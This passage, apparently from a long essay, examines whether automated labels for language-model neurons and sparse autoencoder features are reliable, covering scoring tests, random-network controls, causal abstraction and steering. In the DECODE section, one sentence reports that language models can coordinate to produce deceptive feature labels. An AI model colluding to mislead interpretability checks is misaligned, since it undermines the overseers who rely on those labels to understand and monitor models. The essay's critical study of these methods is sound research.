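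Huang and colleagues tested a random sample of 300 of these high-scoring labels for two kinds of error. To find cases where a neuron stayed inactive on text its label covered, they asked GPT-3.5 for twenty words or phrases that fit each label and had it put each into a sentence. To find cases where a neuron activated on text outside its label, they searched a large collection of text for passages that activated it and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them. They checked the resulting sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and discarded the wrong or ambiguous ones.

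| GPT-4's label | Active, as expected | Silent, though the label applies | Active, though the label doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | "Wednesday" | "Thursday" | A sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence |
| Four-digit years | "1959" | "2003" | A sentence about improving a website |
| Colour words | A violet and pink sky | "magenta" | A sentence about opening a bakery |

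Average precision was 0.64, so the neurons did not activate on about a third of the texts that their labels covered. Average recall was 0.50, so half of the texts that activated the neurons fell outside their labels. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.56. When Huang and colleagues randomly gave neurons the labels of other neurons, the F1 score was zero. The labels contained real information about the neurons, but much less than scores of 0.8 suggest.

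Within the sample, labels with higher simulation scores didn't do better on the new test (the correlation was −0.1). But every label in it had a simulation score of at least 0.8, and a correlation is hard to detect over such a narrow range.

Huang and colleagues explain with an invented example how a bad label can get a perfect simulation score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI scored each label on ten texts, five from the neuron's top examples and five chosen at random. The label's mistake shows up only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If a fraction $p$ of all texts do, the probability of this is

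$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

When "2001" occurs in one text in a thousand, the test misses the mistake 99.5% of the time and gives a perfect score to a label that is wrong for half of what it covers.

The stricter test isn't entirely fair to OpenAI, which had claimed only that the best labels explain a neuron's strongest activity. Huang and colleagues counted any activity above zero, so if a neuron responded strongly to Wednesdays and faintly to many other things, its label would score badly on recall. Their precision figure also gives a rare word on GPT-3.5's list the same weight as a common one. But a reader who sees the label "days of the week" can't tell that it was meant to cover only strong activity, or that it fails for Thursday.

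They also trained small probes to predict from 16 neurons at once. With that many neurons, the labels hardly mattered. A probe that used neurons with similar labels reached an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for one that used random neurons.

### Detection scoring and rare features

Predicting a feature's activation on every token is slow and difficult, so many researchers now use an easier test called detection scoring. Paulo and colleagues included it in their open system for labelling SAE features. A language model reads the label and a shuffled set of texts, then predicts whether the feature is active in each one. The score is the share of correct predictions, so random guessing averages 0.5.

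They also used two related tests, fuzzing and embedding scoring. In fuzzing, the scoring model receives texts with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activated the feature. A label that does well on detection but badly on fuzzing probably identifies the right kind of passage but the wrong words in it. Embedding scoring measures whether a numerical summary of the label is closer to summaries of texts that activate the feature than to summaries of other texts. This test doesn't need a language model to make a judgement.

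Tests usually include similar numbers of texts that activate the feature and texts that don't. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on numerical summaries of more than 420,000 scientific abstracts. They tested each label on only six abstracts, three that activated the feature and three that didn't. A language model rated its confidence that each abstract activated the feature on a scale from −1 to 1, and they correlated these ratings with whether it did. Across their autoencoders, the median correlation ranged from 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science and from 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy. Smaller autoencoders had higher correlations, probably because their features were broader and easier to name.

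The equal numbers solve one problem but create another, as an invented example shows. Suppose a researcher runs a model on 1,000,000 tokens. A feature is active on 1,000 of them, and its label applies to 2,000, including 800 of the tokens where the feature is active.

| | Feature active | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label applies | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Label doesn't apply | 200 | 997,800 | 998,000 |
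| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The label's recall is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Its precision is 800 out of 2,000, or 40%, so the feature is inactive on most tokens the label covers.

Accuracy over all tokens would be useless for testing the label because the feature is so rarely active. The label's predictions are correct for 99.86% of tokens, but always predicting that the feature is inactive would be correct for 99.9%. Testers therefore use a balanced sample.

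Suppose, then, that the tester picks 100 tokens on which the feature is active and 100 random tokens on which it is silent. The label gives the right answer for about 80 of the active ones. It wrongly applies to 1,200 of the 999,000 silent tokens, which is 0.12%, so it gives the right answer for nearly all of the 100 silent ones. The expected score is

$$\frac{80 + 99.88}{200} \approx 90\%$$

In about 89% of such tests, the sample would contain no tokens that the label wrongly covers, so the tester would measure a precision of 100% when the true figure is 40%.

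Correlation also depends on the sample. If we count activity as 1 and inactivity as 0, the correlation between label and feature is about 0.82 on the balanced sample and about 0.57 on the full million tokens, so the same label would pass a cut-off of 0.8 only on the balanced sample.

Researchers also can't use the balanced test to work out how to improve the label. A better label that covered the same 800 active tokens and none of the 1,200 silent ones would score 90.0%, compared with 89.9% for the original. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a good explanation should be hard to vary, meaning that changing it should make it fit the evidence worse. This label is easy to vary by the balanced test, because removing more than half of the tokens it covers barely changes its score.

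More random silent tokens would eventually reveal the problem, but a tester would need about 8,300 of them to expect ten mistakes. Testing tokens that the *label* applies to would take far fewer. Of 100 such tokens, the feature would be active on about 40, so the label would be wrong about the other 60 or so. Huang and colleagues used a similar method when they asked for words that fitted each label.

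How much a precision of 40% matters depends on how the feature is used. When the feature is active, the label is right four times out of five, which may be good enough for someone exploring what a model has learned. But anyone using the feature to detect what the label names would miss 60% of the cases. If the label were "harmful requests", they would miss most harmful requests, and they could not have known this from the detection score of 90%.

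### How often a feature responds to new texts of the same kind

When a label has low precision, the label may be too broad, or the feature may respond to some texts but not to others just like them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated these two explanations by testing features without using their labels. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activated it and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new passages of the same kind. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of new passages that activated it.

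In early trials, they had also shown the language model the feature's automatic label, and the new passages activated the feature less often. After reading samples, they thought this happened because the labels were sometimes too general and imprecise. This preliminary observation suggests that the examples contained information missing from the labels.

Their main experiment used an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 10,000 features and kept 2,061. The others were active too rarely to supply 15 examples in 2 million tokens, or often stopped being active when the team cut the examples to short passages. Most of the features they kept had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9 on an automated test, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

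That is 6% and 2% of the well-labelled features. Ten passages per feature is a small sample, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would score 0.5 or lower about 15% of the time. But chance can hardly explain scores of 0.2 or lower. Label scores and sensitivity were only weakly correlated (0.24), so a researcher who relied on the label scores would have had no reason to suspect these features.

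A feature might fail to activate on a new passage because GPT-4.1-mini wrote one that didn't resemble the originals. To check this, Tian and colleagues had people compare new passages with the feature's examples, without telling them where the new passages came from. The raters judged 79% of the 62 passages that had failed to activate their feature to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated it. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated. As far as people could tell, the features were failing to activate on texts of the right kind.

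One known cause is feature absorption. If an SAE has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra, it can reduce its sparsity penalty on a passage about algebra by activating only the algebra feature. The mathematics feature then fails to activate on algebra, but its top examples still make it look like a good detector of mathematics, so a label based on them won't include the exception.

Absorption would also fit what Tian and colleagues found when they compared autoencoders of different sizes. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for autoencoders with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million. The decline also appeared in smaller autoencoders of seven designs, including one meant to avoid the problems of large dictionaries. Larger autoencoders find more specific features, but on average those features detect their own concepts less completely.

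These averages describe only the features that survived the selection, which removed 51% of the features tested at the smallest autoencoder size and 79% at the largest. Features that depend on a long stretch of earlier text were especially likely to be removed. A feature for a character who is keeping a secret might well be one of these, since the relevant facts may be pages back. This test therefore provides little evidence about the labels of such features, though these are among the labels people most want to trust.

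### Finding out why a label fails

A low score may mean that the label missed an obvious pattern or that the feature has no pattern to describe, so the score alone doesn't show a researcher what to fix. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a visual tool for sorting such failures and tested it on all 16,384 features of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. They also worried that language models now both write and score the labels. Other researchers have found that language models can coordinate to produce deceptive labels, and even models that don't deceive may share blind spots.

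Each feature had 20 example passages, taken evenly from four levels of activity, and three labels written by different language models. Each label had a detection, a fuzzing and an embedding score. Three researchers experienced with SAEs then spent about two hours each inspecting features and sorting them into five categories. They gave final categories to 88, 85 and 106 features by hand, and classifiers trained on their decisions sorted the rest.

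| Category | First expert | Second expert | Third expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy: no coherent pattern in the examples | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Labels missed a pattern in the wording | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Labels missed a pattern in the topic or context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Two features split one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

In all three counts, about half of the features had adequate labels, and most of the others were noisy. If that is right, better labelling would help with only a small share of the failures, because most of the bad labels belong to features that nobody could label well. The experts disagreed a lot about the smaller categories, and their totals for those categories are little more than guesses.

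Kim and colleagues then tested how well the automatic scores would have done alone. They made a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had categorised by hand. Claude Opus 4.8 and one member of the team judged these features separately, and the team member then chose the final category. They measured performance with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five categories so that rare categories count as much as common ones.

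A rule based only on scores got 0.36. Each expert's session, including the features that a classifier had sorted, got 0.37 to 0.41, and the three experts together got 0.62. The rule identified only 10% of the noisy features and passed 58% of them as well explained, while the individual experts' sessions identified 67% to 87% of the noisy features.

The comparison exaggerates how bad the scores are. The rule accepted a label if its average score was above 0.35, although guessing gives 0.5 on these scales. A stricter cut-off could have caught more of the noisy features. The comparison also favors the experts' combined result, because an expert had judged every feature in the reference set by hand. On the features that the classifiers had sorted, the sessions scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The reference categories are one person's opinion, formed with help from a language model, as Kim and colleagues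 acknowledge. The study is better evidence that labels for noisy features can pass automatic tests than of how many do.

An expert could see some of the failures only by comparing two features. One was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and the other on "state". Each label fitted its feature's examples, but the first feature was inactive on "state", for reasons unrelated to meaning. A test of the "sta" feature against random texts on which it is inactive would probably miss this exception, for the same reason it would miss "2001".

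A label can also affect the person checking it. One expert read the machine-written labels before the examples. For a feature that the labels connected with "missing", the expert at first found few matches and marked the label for revision, but later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and changed the verdict to "well explained". The same expert reversed two other verdicts in this way. Kim and colleagues treat the reversals as anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an earlier suggestion. The two experts who formed their own guess first made no such reversals. But "citation omitted" is about something missing, so the label may have helped the expert see a pattern that was there. Rereading the same twenty passages won't settle this, but checking whether the feature responds to new text would. One of the other experts asked for a way to do that.

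### What a perfect score would show

Suppose a label passed all of these tests. The tester searched a large and varied collection of texts for mistakes in both directions, and found that the feature was active on every text the label covered and on no others. This would show that the label matches the feature's activity on the texts tested.

How far a label's match with a feature's activity extends beyond the tested texts depends on how the tester chose those texts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that new data can come from the same source as the old, or a critic can look for cases likely to refute the explanation. For neuron 221 in BERT, the label "questions about what a song means" might have predicted activity very well on new Quora questions. Its failure became clear when the texts came from Wikipedia and novels instead.

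Even if a label matched a feature's activity on every possible text, that wouldn't settle what the feature represents. "Smoke, steam or dust" describes what sets off a smoke alarm, but it is a poor account of what the alarm detects. A researcher could similarly lengthen the label for neuron 221 to "questions about what a song means, or sentences that begin with a date, or people taking things out of pockets". That label would predict the neuron's activity across the three collections better than any of its parts, but few people would conclude that BERT has a concept that combines songs, dates and pockets.

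## Controls: whether labels also fit when there is nothing to find

Feature labels for a trained network need to be compared with labels for a network that can't have learned any concepts. If the labelling procedure produces equally good labels for both, a good score is no evidence that a feature in the trained network represents a concept.

Bayes' theorem makes this exact. Let $C$ be the hypothesis that a feature corresponds to a concept the network learned, and $S$ the finding that its label scores well. Then

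$$\frac{P(C \mid S)}{P(\text{not } C \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid C)}{P(S \mid \text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)}$$

Suppose a researcher initially thinks $C$ is 50% likely, and 90% of features with learned concepts score well. If only 10% of other features score well, a good score raises the probability of $C$ to 90%. If 88% of them do, it rises only to 50.6%. She can't determine which case she is in just by scoring labels on a trained network, so she needs a control.

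Some early work on SAEs included limited controls. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* compared SAE features with baselines, and repeated the scoring on random fragments of text instead of a mixture of top examples and random ones. The scores fell significantly, but SAE features still scored higher than the baselines, especially in early layers. This suggests that SAEs pick good directions to label, but it doesn't show that training put concepts in those directions.

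### Labels for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used networks with random weights as a control. A transformer is the type of network behind current language models. The team worked with open models from the Pythia family, choosing sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and compared five versions:

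- the trained model;
- the model as it was before training began;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors for individual tokens) left in place;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of the embedding each time a token occurs, so that no word looks the same twice.

The noise version gives an SAE no consistent information about the text, so labels for that SAE's features should score no better than guessing. For each version, the team trained SAEs on the activations at various layers and sampled 100 features from each SAE. A Llama model with 70 billion weights wrote the labels and performed the fuzzing test. The score was the probability of ranking a correctly marked passage above a wrongly marked one, so guessing would score 0.5.

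For the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise version stayed near 0.5. For the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues also found a clear difference between trained and random single-layer networks. The warning is therefore most serious for large models, which people most want to understand.

Label scores were also poor at detecting a bad SAE. Heap and colleagues trained very small SAEs on the billion-weight model. These had only twice as many features as the activations had dimensions, with four features active per token. Standard reconstruction measures clearly separated them from the normal SAEs, but the labels of the small SAEs scored about as well.

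The labels themselves make the problem easier to see. All three features below come from networks that had learned nothing.

| Active token | Where it occurred in the top examples | Gist of the label |
|---|---|---|
| "papers" | Abrasive papers, written papers, a vehicle's papers | The word "papers", often for written documents |
| "Christian" | Hans Christian Andersen (twice), Christian leaders | Names and nouns, often connected with religion or technology |
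| "Stark" | Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions, Tony Stark | People or entities that possess or have authority over something |

If the "Stark" label had appeared in a trained model, someone might have listed it as a concept of authority. But the feature is active on a single token, and the idea of authority comes entirely from the model that wrote the label. A good test might reject this label, but it would have no reason to reject the one for "papers", which is correct.

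Heap and colleagues also looked for a measure that would tell the networks apart. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's activity that falls on token $t$, the entropy of its activity is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one active equally on eight different tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. It tended to be lower in the random networks, where features did not become more complex in later layers. Some features in the trained models had both high entropy and high scores: they were active on many different words, and their labels still predicted which ones. In the random networks, scores fell as entropy rose. A good score for a feature that responds to many different words is therefore much better evidence of learning than the same score for a feature active only on "papers".

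### What a random network inherits from its inputs

It may seem odd that a random network has features worth labelling at all. The explanation is that text has structure before any network reads it, and random weights don't destroy that structure. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Let $z$ be a list of features of the text, few of them present at once, and let the input be $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $D$ gives each feature a direction and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A layer that multiplies its input by a random matrix $W$ produces

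$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The same features are present along the new directions in $WD$, and an SAE may be able to find them. In further experiments, passing data through a small random network seemed to make the activations even sparser. The team leaves open how much each effect contributes.

The label "papers" correctly describes when the untrained feature activates, so the labelling procedure did not invent the pattern. But the pattern came from the text, so it doesn't show that the network learned a concept. On a teleological theory, the feature has no content because no training gave it a function. A theory that requires only information would count it as representing the word.

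How much interpretable structure a random network inherits from its input depends on the kind of data. When Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on networks that processed chess games, the trained networks yielded far more meaningful features than the random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that concepts in language often match words that occur rarely, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork (an attack on two pieces at once) needn't correspond to anything sparse in the input.

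### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the analysis that was standard at the time. Some parts of its brain appeared to respond to human emotions. The scientists had deliberately not corrected for the number of places they tested. If you test 1,000 places with no real effect, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, you should expect about 50 false discoveries.

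*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, argues that interpretability has the same problem and a worse one. The team gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights. Some patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. A routine correction would remove the weak correlations. The worse problem, which is harder to deal with, is that a result can be much better than guessing but no better than a random network would produce.

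To catch these, the team ran the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network. If $B$ is the number of copies and $k$ of them do at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

With 100 copies, of which 12 do at least as well, $p$ is 13/101, or about 0.13, so the finding fails the usual 0.05 threshold. The method doesn't need much compute, since 20 copies can give a p-value as low as 0.048.

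The team tried the test on three things a probe might find in a network.

| What the probe predicts | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with 100 randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | Much better at every layer | Not reliably better at any layer |
| Parts of speech (BERT) | Large effects | Better only in the middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of named places (Pythia) | Much better, even from the embeddings alone | Better in the final layers |

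In the geography experiment, the embeddings accounted for about 45% of the variation in location before any layer had processed them. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. That improvement was small but very reliable, and it is the only part of the result that can be attributed to the trained layers.

These comparisons don't show that BERT lacks information about parts of speech in its other layers. Much of that information is in the embeddings and is still present after they pass through random layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends choosing the control to suit the claim. For example, keeping the embeddings and randomising the rest of the network tests whether the layers added anything. Researchers need this control to claim that the network *worked out* that a passage is about bureaucracy, but not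 to claim only that a feature is active on "papers".

### A weak score and a true label

This doesn't make the "Golden Gate Bridge" label false. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture information from trained models that random models lack, but they object to using average label scores as proof of this.

The evidence for the bridge feature is much stronger than a score alone, because the feature also responded to the bridge in other languages and in photographs. An untrained network starts with unrelated vectors for the English and Chinese tokens, so we have no reason to expect one of its features to respond to the bridge in both languages. Repeating the experiment on a version of the model with random weights would test this directly, and I expect it would find no such feature.

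A high score on a weak metric doesn't show whether the network learned the concept that the label names. Other evidence can still support the label, but most labels in a database of a million features have been through an automatic test at most.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives another reason not to treat scores as a measure of what a network has learned. It compares a sparse network, in which only a few neurons can be active at once, with two dense networks. GPT-4o mini described 100 randomly chosen neurons from each network and used the descriptions to classify new examples. Accuracy averaged 0.866 for the sparse network, 0.605 for an ordinary dense network that predicted text equally well, and 0.667 for a dense network of the same width.

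The dense network that scored 0.605 predicted text as well as the sparse one, so it can't have learned much less. Its knowledge was harder to describe one neuron at a time. The comparison at equal width also suggests that sparsity, rather than size, produced the high score of 0.866. Testing a sparse network with random weights would help show how much of that score depends on learning.

### Fitting any algorithm to any network

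Beyond labeling features, a researcher may claim that a network carries out a certain algorithm, with a part of the network for each step. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out a theory meant to keep such claims from becoming "just-so" stories, unconnected to how the network works. The theory requires that changes inside the network have the same effects as the matching changes in the algorithm.

Take the prompt "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right answer is "Juana". A simple algorithm checks whether the giver was named first or second and then answers with the other name. To test whether a model uses it, an experimenter can:

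1. Run the model on a sentence in which the giver was named *first*, and record the activations that supposedly store this fact.
2. Run the model on the original prompt and copy those activations in.
3. Check whether the model now answers "Kristi", as the algorithm would if someone changed its stored value from "second" to "first".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the result the algorithm predicts. The relevant information may be spread over many neurons, so experimenters first transform the activations with a reversible function called an alignment map. They make the swap in the transformed activations and then reverse the transformation.

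Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, if the alignment map can be as complicated as the researcher likes, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, given five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, and every layer must have some activations that lead to each possible output. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and it must solve the task.

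Roughly, the trick works because the activations identify the input. A powerful enough map can compute from them whatever the algorithm would compute, and then set the activations to values that make the network give the required answer. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performed.

Sutter and colleagues got similar results even from networks that could not do the task. They aligned a small random network with an algorithm for comparing two equalities and reached an accuracy of over 80%. On the task about names, they reached 100% with random versions of Pythia.

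This theorem is a formal counterpart of the worry about mappings, and it goes further than Putnam's rock argument. The alignment map meets Block's requirement that a mapping also cover what would have happened in other circumstances, because the swaps test that. It also supplies the separate parts that Chalmers asked for, but they are parts of the transformed activations, so the map can create them. The theorem shows how much depends on defining an interpretation that leaves the computing to the system, a definition Cummins couldn't give.

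The result can be avoided by allowing only linear maps, which can rotate or reflect the space of activations but can't bend it. For the Pythia model with 410 million weights, a complicated map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, including before it began. A linear map came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may compute part of the answer themselves.

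Another restriction is to test the map on new material. A map that Sutter and colleagues fitted on one set of names failed on another. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists for a known set of inputs, but not that a map learned from some inputs will work on others.

An SAE feature is a single direction, so a label on it already respects something like the linear restriction, but the label's wording is still unrestricted. A label that lists enough alternatives, like the long one for BERT's neuron 221, is flexible enough to fit the data, much as a complicated map is. As with the map, the remedy is to test the label on texts that weren't used to write it.

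### Several circuits in one network

Restricting the map may still leave more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* studied networks small enough to list every candidate, so the search could not have overlooked the real one. It found several circuits, several interpretations of a single circuit, several algorithms that aligned causally with the same network, and single algorithms that aligned with different parts of that network.

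*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the simplest example of how this happens. An input $X$ is either 0 or 1. Two units, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If an experimenter ablates one unit, the network still works, so the other looks like the whole mechanism. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle which unit to choose, because both are the same size and have the same role.

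A different experiment does help. With $X$ at 0, she forces $A$ to 1, and the output changes to 1, which refutes the claim that only $B$ matters. Forcing $B$ to 1 refutes the claim that only $A$ matters, so the only remaining candidate is the circuit containing both. This experiment was easy to choose because the two routes were known in advance. In a language model, a backup route may operate only in some contexts, and researchers don't know beforehand which changes will reveal it.

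### Units that depend on the autoencoder

SAE features have a similar problem, which starts before anyone labels them. Researchers had hoped that SAEs would find canonical units, meaning one complete list of features that can't be broken down further. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) stitched together features from different SAEs and showed that the lists were incomplete. They also trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first, and found that features from a large SAE were often combinations of features from a smaller one.

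A larger autoencoder therefore does more than represent the same things in finer detail. When one "San Francisco" feature becomes eleven, some of the eleven may themselves be mixtures of broader features, so they are not necessarily the real units. Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for another way to find canonical units or choosing the autoencoder size that suits the job.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) examines splitting with a concept that has an exact definition, the first letter of a word. It tests how well a probe limited to a fixed number of SAE features can identify words that begin with a given letter. Adding a second feature made little difference for N but made the probe much more accurate for L, which indicates that the autoencoder had split "begins with L" between two features.

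Splitting does less harm than absorption, in which a narrower feature activates in place of a broader one in some cases. An invented example shows how absorption can lower the sparsity penalty used in training. Suppose the model's activations for "London" are the sum of two directions at right angles, each of length 1. One stands for "begins with L" and the other for the city. An autoencoder with a feature for each would activate both at strength 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. If the London feature's direction instead combined the two, that feature alone would reconstruct the activations just as well. The combined direction has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty would be only about $1.41\lambda$.

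The loss is lower when the L feature stays inactive on "London", even though the label "begins with L" applies to that word. *A is for Absorption* found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs, which fits the finding that features in larger SAEs are less sensitive.

The exception comes from the autoencoder. In the example, the model's activations for "London" still contain the direction for "begins with L", so a researcher would be wrong to conclude from the inactive feature that the model had missed the first letter. The same mistake is possible with an inactive "deception" feature.

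### When several descriptions are true

A defender of labels can reply that having several good descriptions is different from having none. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) make a similar point about theories of language in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*. They argue that language models are compatible with generative linguistics, which explains sentences by formal rules and structures, and are also a success for the rival view that people learn language from patterns of use. A model could contain the structures that the first theory describes and have learned them in the way the second describes.

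Given this reply, we can't conclude that a description is false just because another one also fits. Whether two descriptions can both be true depends on how strong they are. In the network with two copying units, "$A$ is enough" and "$B$ is enough" are both true, but "only $A$ matters" and "only $B$ matters" are both false. Likewise, the label for the broad "San Francisco" feature and the eleven labels for the narrow ones can all be right, as long as nobody says that either set gives *the* concepts the model uses.

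A researcher can believe that a network has one real algorithm, but needs evidence to identify it. Until that evidence is available, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that survives the tests. For a feature labelled "deception", the explanations "lies in stories" and "the model is misleading the user" could both fit the same forty passages of fiction. A researcher could distinguish between them by testing the feature on a conversation in which the model tells a user something false, where the two explanations make different predictions.

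## Interventions: whether a feature does what its label says

A feature could be active on every text about coffee and still have no effect on what the model writes. Most label scores wouldn't reveal this, because they measure only how well the label matches when the feature is active. To test whether the feature also has the effect its label suggests, an experimenter changes the feature while the model is running and checks whether the output changes accordingly.

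### Steering, ablation and swapping

The usual interventions differ only in the value the experimenter gives the feature. Let $x$ be the activations at a token, $f_i$ the feature's strength there and $w_i$ its direction. To set the strength to $\alpha$, she replaces $x$ with

$$x + (\alpha - f_i)\,w_i$$

and lets the later layers run as usual. The rest of the activations, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, stay the same.

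Researchers usually steer with a high $\alpha$. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, it was ten times the feature's highest normal value. If the model then brings up the subject of the label, this shows that raising the feature this far is *sufficient* to change the output on the prompts tested. At its ordinary strength, the feature may do something else, or nothing.

Ablation sets $\alpha$ to zero. If the model can then no longer answer questions about coffee, it needed the feature's contribution to answer them. The experimenter also has to check that the model can still answer questions about other subjects, since ablation can do general damage. If nothing changes, the feature may do nothing, or another part of the network may do the same job.

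Ablation has also shown that a feature's activity is a poor guide to its effect. In a footnote highlighted by *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026), Templeton and colleagues compared the results of ablating features with two quicker measurements, each feature's activation and an estimate of its influence on the output. The estimate matched the ablation results much better.

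In a swap, $\alpha$ is the strength the feature had on a different text. The model produces such values on its own, so an effect is less likely to come from pushing the feature out of its normal range. A swap also tests more of the label, because the experimenter has to predict what the output will change *to*.

A researcher testing a label should predict both what an intervention will change and what it will leave the same. RAVEL, a benchmark that Jing Huang and colleagues published in 2024, tests both. Suppose a researcher claims to have found where a model stores the country a city is in. She copies the relevant values from a run on "Tokyo" into a run on "Paris". The model should now place Paris in Japan, but its answers about the language people speak in Paris should not change. One score measures how often the intended attribute changes, another measures how often the other attributes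 stay the same, and the benchmark averages the two. Replacing everything about Paris with everything about Tokyo would get nearly full marks on the first score but very low marks on the second.

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) ran this kind of test on SAEs for GPT-2 to see whether separate features carried a city's country and its continent. The SAEs struggled to match a baseline that used ordinary neurons. But a low score for keeping attributes apart could mean either that the features mix country with continent or that the model works out the continent from the country. In the second case, a model made to place Paris in Japan should also place it in Asia.

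### Labels from inputs and labels from outputs

The standard labelling procedure uses only the texts that activate a feature, so the label may not describe what the feature does. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared these input labels with two kinds of output label. For the first, they multiplied the feature's direction by the matrix that converts the model's final activations into a score for each possible next token. A language model then wrote a label from the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. For the second, they amplified the feature on 32 random prompts and based the label on the tokens whose scores changed most.

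Each label then went through two tests. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the feature's average activity was higher on the first five. In the output test, the team steered the model using the feature as it continued openings such as "I think", then repeated this with two random features. GPT-4o mini then had to pick which of the three sets of texts fitted the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

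The team tested more than 12,000 features and neurons from four models. Input labels scored higher on the input test and output labels on the output test, often by large margins of up to 15% to 30%. Labels based on both kinds of evidence usually scored highest on both tests. But the tests are lenient, because a label only has to fit its feature better than it fits two random ones. "Coffee" could easily pass the output test for a feature that promotes drinks in general.

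To find out how often the two kinds of label diverge, the team compared them by hand for 100 features of Gemma 2:

- For 41%, the labels were similar.
- For 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label.
- For another 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together. One feature had the input label "political events and milestones" and an output label about days, weeks and months.
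- For 13%, the labels had no clear relation. One feature's input label concerned notable locations and organisations, and its output label concerned self-reflection and purpose.

The labels differed for 59% of the features, but most of these differences are not contradictions. The comparison covered only labels that had passed both tests, so it left out every feature whose input label failed to describe its output. That kind of divergence matters most to someone who relies on input labels.

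Labels for some features need to cover both what activates the feature and what amplifying it produces. One feature was active on sentences about competition in business, and amplifying it produced words about war. "Business competition" and "war" are each partly right, and together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Output labels can also help when a feature has no recorded activity to describe. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output evidence to write prompts for 1,850 features that Neuronpedia listed as never active. They activated 576 of them, in most cases with a single token after the marker that opens a text.

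### The coffee feature

Ronge and colleagues tried to repeat Templeton and colleagues' results on a model that outsiders can inspect, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They used a public set of 32 SAEs, one for each layer, with about 32,000 features each and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini. Under their working definition, a feature that represents a concept must be active when the concept occurs in the input, and changing the feature must alter the concept's role in the output.

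Some features met this standard. Feature 9463 in layer 18 is labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It was active on "coffee" and "espresso" in an English passage and on coffee terms in German and Japanese translations, though it missed some related words, such as "portafilter" and "crema". Its activity also rose steadily across four groups of sentences that the team had ranked by relevance to coffee. Steering the feature changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. Features for sadness, for lists and for phrases like "would have" also behaved largely as labelled.

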